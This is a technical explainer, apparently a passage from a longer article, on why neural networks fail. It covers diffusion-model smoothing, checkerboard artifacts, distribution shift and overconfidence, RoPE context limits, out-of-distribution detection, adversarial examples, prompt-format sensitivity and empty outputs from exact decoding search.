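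Removing the smoothing altogether would be a bad idea. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows in simple settings that smoothing also lets a model produce new examples between its training examples. With the exact score of a finite training set, the generation process would lead back to the training images. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that not every interpolation is an error, and an interpolation between two views of a face may be a good new face. Hands are presumably difficult because fingers come in whole numbers, while the network's internal representation varies continuously.

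Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, regard interpolation as only a partial explanation. For each of 128 generated hands, they estimated the number of independent ways the model could vary the image. Malformed hands tended to have more, as if the number of fingers could vary in the same way as skin tone or pose. This measure separated good hands from bad ones better than the method of Aithal and colleagues, which checks how much the predicted final image fluctuates during the last steps of generation. This result does not establish that the extra variability causes the malformed hands, and Sobieski and colleagues describe the root causes as an open question.

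A rival explanation is that the network's layout makes it use too little of the picture. According to *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), each small patch depends, late in the process, only on pixels less than about five away. A patch can therefore turn into part of a sleeve or trouser leg regardless of how many the picture already has. The theory closely predicted the output of networks trained on small pictures of clothes, including garments with the wrong number of sleeves or legs. Neither explanation depends on bad training images, and both could be true, since a network might learn too smooth a score and also use too little of the picture.

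### A pattern that appears before training

The clearest case of an architectural fault is the faint checkerboard pattern that covered the pictures made by many older image generators. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to the way these networks enlarge small images.

The operation, called deconvolution or transposed convolution, uses each input pixel to add values to a small window of the output. The width of the window is the kernel size, and the stride is how far the window shifts from one input pixel to the next. With kernel 3 and stride 2, in one dimension, the first input pixel adds to output pixels 1 to 3, the second to 3 to 5 and the third to 5 to 7. Output pixels 3 and 5 therefore receive values from two inputs, while 2, 4 and 6 receive values from only one.

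In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply. The table shows how many input pixels reach each output pixel away from the edges.

| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If every input pixel has the same value and all the weights are equal, some output pixels are still four times as bright as others. The effect is strongest in vivid colours because they are far from the average colour. A network can produce the average colour by adding a constant to every pixel, but the further a colour is from that average, the more the network relies on the operation that causes this unevenness.

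Training could in principle cancel the pattern. In one dimension, weights of ½, 1 and ½ would work, because pixels written twice would receive ½ each time. But cancelling the pattern restricts what the layer can compute, and in practice networks do not learn to avoid it completely.

Odena and colleagues also looked at the output of networks with random weights, before any training. The checkerboard pattern was already there, so the training data cannot have caused it. They then replaced the operation with one that enlarges the image by copying pixels and then applies an ordinary filter. When they made this change in every layer, the pattern was absent both before and after training.

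A window size that is a multiple of the stride also evens out the counts. With a window size of 4 and a stride of 2, each output pixel receives contributions from two inputs in one dimension and from four in two dimensions. Networks with even counts still often learn a milder checkerboard. Some image generators learn from the corrections of a second network, which is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Odena and colleagues found that a stride of 2 in the second network's first layer could also produce a strong pattern. This pattern arises during training, but the uneven corrections come from the second network's layout, not its example pictures.

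## What does a network do with inputs unlike its training data?

A checkerboard pattern can appear in any image a network generates, but many other faults appear only when an input differs from the training examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Let P_train(x) be the probability that input x turns up in the training set, P_deploy(x) the probability that it turns up in use, and P(y | x) the probability that y is the right answer to x.

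Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, as with the cow on the beach. P_deploy(x) then differs from P_train(x), but P(y | x) stays the same. In other cases P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, the answer to "Who is the president of France?" may change after an election, however often the question occurred in training.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss two medical examples. An eye clinic may use a type of camera that was absent from the training set, which changes the pictures but not the disease. A skin-cancer program relied heavily on the ink that doctors use to mark suspicious lesions. In its training photographs, an unmarked mole was probably one that a doctor had already judged harmless. In use, it may be one that no doctor has examined, so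 the same picture carries a different risk. Training on pictures from more cameras should help with the first problem, but more photographs from the original clinics would not help with the second, because even a network that had perfectly learned the relation between picture and risk at those clinics would be wrong.

Even photographs of household objects can be out of distribution. People seldom photograph a chair lying on its back, but they easily recognize one. ObjectNet, a collection of test photographs, shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. D'Amour and colleagues found that a standard image classifier labelled 75.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 25.9% of ObjectNet's. Some of this gap comes from the choice of objects, because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the classifier's categories, and these seem to be harder than average even in ordinary photographs.

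### Does confidence rise or fall?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a very common kind of network becomes more confident, in one particular sense, as inputs grow stranger, when it should become less confident. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

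As we multiply an input by a growing number α, the set of active units changes at first but eventually stops changing, because there are only finitely many such sets. From then on, every logit rises or falls at a steady rate, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit. For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.2 × α, softmax gives the top class 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final formula. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because a larger α cancels it out.

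Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise until each classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training set. When they forced the results back into the valid pixel range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

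Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that looks like the reverse. As inputs became less familiar, predictions usually drifted towards one constant answer, the best guess for someone who can't see the input at all. In symbols, it is the constant f that minimises the average training loss

(1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right answer to example i and L is the penalty for answering f. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the constant is 10% for each. For a network that predicts a person's age along with a margin of error, it is the average age with a wide margin.

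The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and measured unfamiliarity by how easily a second, simple model could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily it could, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant. The evidence is weakest for text. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only new reviews that the classifier got wrong, to strengthen the shift. Wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence, so this choice may have produced some of the drift toward the constant.

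Kang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the networks. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

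In some cases, the internal signal grew instead, and the predictions moved away from the constant. This happened when the researchers slightly altered pictures of digits to mislead a classifier, and when speckled noise was added to photographs of faces for a network that estimated age. The age network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

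The two findings are compatible because multiplying an input strengthens the signal inside the network, whereas an unfamiliar pattern of normal strength usually weakens it. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, which excludes the multiplication in Hein and colleagues' proof. Hein and colleagues' measurements on real pictures also show some of the drift towards 10%, the confidence of an even guess among ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs of the same kinds and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers. But 80% is still far too high for pictures that belong to none of the ten classes.

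Whether the constant is a safe answer depends on the training objective. Suppose a program earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As inputs become less familiar, a network trained to predict the points for each choice drifts towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so it declines more often. An ordinary classifier cannot decline, so it keeps choosing labels. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of network scored about equally on familiar pictures, but the network that could decline did much better on strange ones.

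For a language model, the best constant guess would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text, with words like "the" and "and" at the top. Kang and colleagues didn't test text generators, so this is an extrapolation. It would fit the explanation of the religious prophecies given by the head of Google Translate, that gibberish input produces whatever is common in the target language. Random draws from these frequencies would also look rather like Grok's word salad. But a request for a PDF is familiar to a chatbot, so if Grok's signal did fade this way, something other than the input probably weakened it.

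### Equal scores, different networks

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but people normally ignore this because the test scores are nearly the same. The test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, though, so the scores are weak evidence of how the networks handle other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

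The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. They also repeated the final stage of training 30 times, from different random starting points, for a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

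| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | Larger network, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed from one another more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A developer couldn't have picked the best copy in advance, since scores on ordinary pictures didn't clearly correlate with scores on damaged ones. The larger network was far more accurate throughout, but its copies varied even more than ResNet-50's on pictures with altered contrast.

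The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of its pictures on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. They often made mistakes on different pictures or gave different wrong labels to the same picture.

The eye-disease program showed the same problem on a smaller scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the last stage. Accuracy varied more between versions on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test, although there were only 287 pictures from that camera. Two versions had predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth, unfamiliar one.

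Retraining with new seeds can therefore help find the cause of a fault. If the training data are misleading, as with the ink marks, every copy should learn the same fault. If the data are consistent with more than one behavior, only some copies will learn it. One of two models trained on the same text may therefore lack a fault by chance, which limits what one can conclude from comparing them. The experiments measured wrong labels, though, not how often changing the seed makes a language model write gibberish.

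### Past the trained context length

An input can differ from the training data in length alone, which is easy to overlook. A language model's context is the text it processes at once, including the reply it has written so far, and training uses contexts only up to some maximum length. A long conversation may exceed this maximum even if nothing else about it is unusual.

The problem arises in the way the network represents word order. For each token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. It scores earlier tokens by how well their keys match the current query, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Without further information, this match would largely ignore order. Most current models with published weights therefore use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, according to *Jet-Long* (2026). RoPE treats each query and key as a set of number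 pairs, or arrows in a plane, and rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score for two tokens then depends on the distance m between them:

S(m) = Σₙ aₙ cos(m × ωₙ + φₙ)

The strengths aₙ and starting angles φₙ come from the tokens' content. The rotation speeds are ωₙ = B^(−n/h), where h is the number of pairs, n runs from 0 to h − 1, and B is a constant, commonly 10,000.

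With 64 pairs, the fastest arrow turns about 57 degrees per token and goes through every angle hundreds of times in a context of 4,096 tokens. The slowest turns about 27 degrees over the whole context. At 8,192 tokens it reaches 54 degrees, and the network hasn't been trained on what a match at that angle should mean. *Jet-Long* lists such unseen angles as one of two reasons for failure and describes the resulting attention scores as erratic.

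The other reason is dilution. If one relevant token scores 8 points higher than every other token, its softmax weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + k), where k is the number of other tokens. That weight is 43% when k is 4,000 but under 9% when k is 32,000.

Either fault can turn fluent text into gibberish. The attention layers mix in information from the wrong earlier words, so the next-token logits no longer fit the text. Each badly chosen token then makes the context longer and less coherent.

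A network's behavior can change abruptly when inputs go beyond its trained range. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) cites user tests of LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, in which prediction error jumped within a narrow range after the trained limit of about 4,000 tokens. These tests were informal and measured how well the model predicted existing text rather than its own output. Still, a model that gives the right next word very little probability must give the wrong words a lot. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a more direct observation from a copying task. Within the trained range of positions, the attention pattern helped to locate the token to copy next. Beyond that range, the pattern became discontinuous and then broke down.

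Developers can slow the rotations so that a longer text stays within familiar angles. To double the context, YaRN, a popular method, roughly halves the slowest speeds and leaves the fastest almost unchanged. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) tested it without further training on long texts in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. Prediction error stayed low, but the model was about as bad at finding a fact placed far back as it would have been with the early part of the text cut off. They argue that the slowly rotating arrows mostly serve to match content, so changing their speed moves attention to the wrong distant words. Users of such a model are less likely to get noise and more likely to get a fluent answer that misses information from early in the text.

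Gelberg and colleagues propose removing the position codes after training and then retraining briefly at the original length. The network can still infer order because each token has access only to the tokens before it. In their tests, on models with up to 7 billion weights, this worked better than slowing the rotations. Models trained without position codes from the start were worse, so the codes seem to be useful mainly during training.

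Wu, Du and Peng (2026) argue in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that long contexts cause problems for RoPE even when its angles are familiar. Fast arrows distinguish neighbouring positions but make scores fluctuate with distance, so a query about a country might favour "France" over "chair" at one distance and "chair" at another. Slow arrows keep the preference stable but hardly distinguish one position from the next. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two tokens must have one of these problems beyond some length. The theorem covers one comparison in one part of one layer, and a model's many other such parts could compensate. It also seems possible to improve models below that length. Adjusting the fast arrows without retraining raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although these are the best results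 from many settings.

### Can software detect unfamiliar inputs?

If a program could recognise an unfamiliar input, it could decline to answer or pass the request to a person. The simplest detector flags an input when the probability of the classifier's top answer falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this as a baseline and warned that the probability is misleading if read as the chance of being right. The detector can still work when the probabilities are too high, as long as they tend to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

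How well a confidence threshold screens out unfamiliar pictures depends on the pictures. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 12% of pictures of clothes and 37% of handwritten letters also passed. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, 78% of the house numbers passed. Training the classifier to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence, cut that figure to 12%. The share of photographs of other animals and objects that passed barely changed, at about 71%.

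Another approach is to train a generative model on the inputs themselves. Such a model can assign a likelihood to any picture, and a low likelihood should mean that the picture is unfamiliar. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. In bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, the figure was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per picture. A filter that rejected unlikely pictures would therefore reject CIFAR-10 photographs before house numbers.

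A biased coin helps explain this. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but so many sequences have 60 heads that nobody ever sees 100 out of 100. Likelihood measures how probable an individual outcome is, not how typical it is. Similarly, pictures of a single colour got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per value.

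Nalisnick and colleagues explain the high likelihood of the house numbers by their pixel values, which have about the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. The house numbers therefore lie near the middle of the training data, where the density is high. The calculation behind this is approximate and covers only a simplified version of the model, but it implies that making a picture greyer should raise its likelihood, and it did. Averaging five models didn't remove the problem, and two other types of generative model had it too.

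Language models are generative models, so the likelihood of a prompt may be an equally poor guide. One remedy, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, is to compare a pretrained model with a version of it that has had further training on the intended kind of text:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

A monotonous text may be likely under both models, but subtraction cancels much of this shared likelihood. The difference indicates whether x resembles the material of the second training stage.

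*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that detectors for image classifiers don't transfer directly to text generators, because many of them rely on a fixed list of classes and a text generator has none. Its method combines information from individual tokens, and it improved detection in summarisation and translation. One of its examples is a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is clear in that case, because the model does only one task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that this boundary has become blurry for models trained on text from across the web, and looks for unusual changes in internal activity from one layer to the next.

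*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the vocabulary as the missing list of classes, so that each next token is a classification. It adapts image methods to find false statements in the model's answers to reasoning tasks, and reports high accuracy from a single answer without extra training. Checking the answer avoids a weakness of input filters, which would have passed the request for a PDF and never checked the word salad that came back.

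## Why can a tiny change to the input change the output completely?

Neural networks can fail on inputs that look almost exactly like ones they handle well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and had a computer search for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a chosen wrong label. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, and a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

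The direction of a change matters much more than its size, so random changes do far less harm than designed ones. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. Changes of about 0.06 designed to fool a particular classifier cut its accuracy to 0%.

The designed changes also worked on other networks to some extent. When the researchers altered digits to fool one of two small networks, the other network got 6.6% or 20.3% of them wrong, depending on which network they had targeted. Somewhat stronger random noise fooled neither. Some of the altered digits even fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits, so a quirk of one training run can't be the whole explanation. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small, improbable pockets among the ordinary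 inputs. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes that later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples fill dense regions.

### Small pushes that add up

Even the simplest classifier has this weakness, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The score then rises most if every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. The total increase is

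ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the best-aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If each value goes up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the score then typically moves by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

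Suppose the score is the logit for "toaster" minus the logit for "cat", and it starts at −4. With only these two classes, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98%. The best-aligned change adds 5.9, which raises the score to +1.9 and lowers the probability of "cat" to 13%. After a random change of the same size, the probability of "cat" is almost certainly still about 98%.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of pictures changed this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adding random noise to the training pictures hardly helped, as expected if random effects cancel. Training on the worst-case changes cut the error rate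 to 17.9%, though the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong.

Modern networks are not linear, and those with ReLU units are linear only piece by piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that the direction between them crosses more pieces than a random direction does. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That seems right if the explanation requires the network to be linear over the whole distance. But a score can keep rising even as its slope changes from piece to piece, so small effects may still add up roughly as Goodfellow and colleagues described.

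### Patterns that people can't see

The arithmetic doesn't explain why a network would respond to such faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that it does so because the patterns help it to find the right answer. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

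average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after the worst small change to each picture. If it doesn't, the feature is useful but fragile, and a small change can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct labels, whichever kind of feature it uses.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph so that an ordinary network would assign it to a new class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, every class had a fixed replacement. A picture of a deer, for instance, might be labelled "dog" and contain a faint pattern that the first network associated with dogs. They trained a second network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

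| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed replacement class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most informative result is in the bottom row, where the second network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Blind guessing would have scored 10%. If the network had learned from what people can see, it would have labelled normal deer "dog" and got almost everything wrong. Its score means that the faint patterns also occur in real photographs of dogs, where they are good evidence of a dog.

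This would also explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would pick up similar patterns. In another test with five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were easier to fool with examples designed for the first network.

These patterns may not be entirely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they guessed correctly more often than chance.

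### Some of them are bugs anyway

The most important objection to Ilyas and colleagues came from Nakkiran (2019), who in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* produced adversarial pictures that exploit the peculiarities of a single network. Under one limit on the size of the change, his pictures fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the usual kind. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on his pictures labelled 2.5% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the usual kind. His pictures therefore contained almost nothing that helps to recognise real objects.

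In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this result. They say they meant to show that fixing every bug would leave the useful but fragile patterns in place, not that such bugs don't exist. They also don't blame the dataset alone, because some architectures might be unable to learn a given pattern.

Another reply, by Gabriel Goh, pointed out that the alterations could have added a weak trace of a visible feature to the pictures with random new labels (the middle row of the table). Engstrom and colleagues answer that the fixed replacement labels guard against this, because the visible features there point to the wrong class. Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was merely copying the first one's behaviour through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but argue that such copying could produce correct labels for new photographs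 only if the copied patterns were useful there. This seems a good answer, and together with Nakkiran's result it suggests that both kinds of adversarial example exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units.

The useful but fragile patterns occur in genuine photographs with correct labels, so someone checking the examples would find nothing to repair. Changing the data can still reduce the problem. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of the training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a much more robust classifier. Unlike ordinary data cleaning, this removes true and useful information from good examples.

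Wrong labels can also make a network fragile, as Nakkiran showed with a very easy task. The network had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the examples mislabelled. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can withstand a change of 0.9 in every pixel. But once the network had been trained until it memorised nearly all the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture. It had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it bent its decision boundary around the wrong labels.

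### From random errors to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a less mysterious explanation. It treats a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier gives the wrong answer beyond some boundary in that space. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies a distance d from the clean picture, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value.

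Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds d, so

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian number falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% this value is −2.33, which puts the nearest error 2.33 × s away. The rest of the noise moves the picture sideways, parallel to the boundary. Over n pixel values, the noise travels a total distance of about s × √n.

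CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values. With s = 0.1, typical noise moves a picture by about 5.54, and the formula gives these distances to the nearest error:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise travels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 times as far |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 times as far |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 times as far |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 times as far |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 times as far |

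If a classifier makes even rare errors under random noise, there is therefore an input close by that it gets wrong. Reducing the error rate under noise from one in a hundred to one in a billion moves the nearest error only about 2.6 times further away. A systematic search will probably find that error, even though random changes may never reveal it.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For most test pictures, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. In one case, a network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Another search, which allowed any wrong label, found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024, so a calculation for one wrong label can badly overstate the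 safe distance.

For pictures that are already noisy, the result holds even if the boundary isn't flat. A theorem about Gaussian distributions implies that, for any classifier with an error rate of μ under the noise, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary makes this distance as large as possible. No such theorem covers the clean picture, so Ford and colleagues rely on measurements for that case. They also found an exception, a digit classifier whose training made it robust to small designed changes but no better at handling noise.

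In most of their tests, however, training against one kind of change also helped with the other. But on CIFAR-10 pictures with severely altered contrast, a network trained on adversarial examples was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

### Changes nobody designed

Ordinary users rarely search for the worst possible change, but routine processing can also cause many errors. Ford and colleagues tested an image classifier that had been trained with added noise, and it correctly labelled 57% of a set of very noisy photographs. It scored only 10% on a published copy of the same test saved as compressed JPEG files. The classifier labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence but labelled the JPEG version "submarine" with 52% confidence, although a person would struggle to tell the two files apart.

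These figures are for the most severe noise level. Averaged over all five levels, compression lowered this classifier's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, while the accuracy of a classifier trained without noise fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Noise training had apparently helped the first classifier handle one exact kind of noise, and compression changed the noise enough to remove most of the benefit.

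The smallest edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token, so text can't be changed as finely as an image, where a pixel can shift by 1/255 of its brightness range. The edit can still seem trivial to a reader. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues inserted single tokens into sentences and got translations "completely untethered from the source material". Many common variants of the translation networks of that time had this weakness. Raunak and colleagues later used the same test in their experiment on memorised sentences.

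Part of this sensitivity arises because the network writes one token at a time. When two candidates for the first word have almost equal logits, a slight change to the input can swap their order. This explains why the wording changes, but a sound translator should still convey the same meaning in different words. A translation about something else entirely suggests that the network is no longer using the source sentence properly. Agarwal and colleagues found characteristic signs of this failure in the networks' attention patterns and in the stability of the part that writes the translation, though these signs don't establish the cause. Adding altered copies of the training examples, known as data augmentation, made the failures significantly less frequent, so the original data may have contained too few small variations on the same sentence.

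### Colons, spaces and capital letters

People who write prompts for language models make many choices that shouldn't matter, such as whether a label reads "Passage:" or "PASSAGE:", or whether the answer starts on a new line. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of these choices on 53 tasks, mostly classification and the rest multiple choice. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by changing only separators, spacing, capitals and the style of numbering. For each task, they calculated the spread

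spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

over ten randomly chosen formats, with the instructions and worked examples otherwise the same.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In every test of the LLaMA-2 models, the spread was at least 15 points on a fifth of the tasks, and the largest difference, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5, which the researchers could access only through its public interface, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Each task was tested with only ten formats, so the true spreads are probably larger.

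A developer can't solve this by looking up the best format, because formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. The choice of format can even change which of two models scores higher. When the scores of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse their order, again by at least two points.

Most of these changes produced wrong answers, not degenerate outputs. The main scoring method compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the model couldn't fail by writing something else. When Sclar and colleagues scored the models' written replies instead, the spreads were even larger. That method also penalises replies that contain none of the permitted answers, and those replies are closer to degenerate outputs.

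The models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the chatbots of 2025 and 2026. Later training may have reduced it, since developers can train a model on the same request in many formats. But the comparison between LLaMA-2 models gives no reason to expect that making a model larger would alone reduce the effect. Every prompt in the tests also contained one or more worked examples in a fixed layout, which people seldom include when they ask a chatbot a question.

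## Why do language models repeat themselves or return nothing?

A language model can go wrong on an ordinary prompt because of how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The most probable reply, which is the obvious one to look for, can be quite unlike a typical reply.

Suppose a good answer is 20 tokens long, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.7. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model also gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the reply immediately, the empty reply is more probable than this answer or any other like it. A search for the single most probable reply would then return nothing every time, even though the non-empty replies together have 99.9% of the probability and a random draw would return nothing only about once in a thousand tries.

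Long answers are at a greater disadvantage because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, the empty reply is more probable than a reply of 66 or more tokens.

### What an exact search finds

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, looked for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. The probability of a text can only fall as it gets longer, so their program could drop a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than a complete one it had already found. This let the program search exactly without checking every possible translation. They compared this exact search with greedy decoding and with beam search, which extended the ten most promising partial translations in parallel.

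| Method | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

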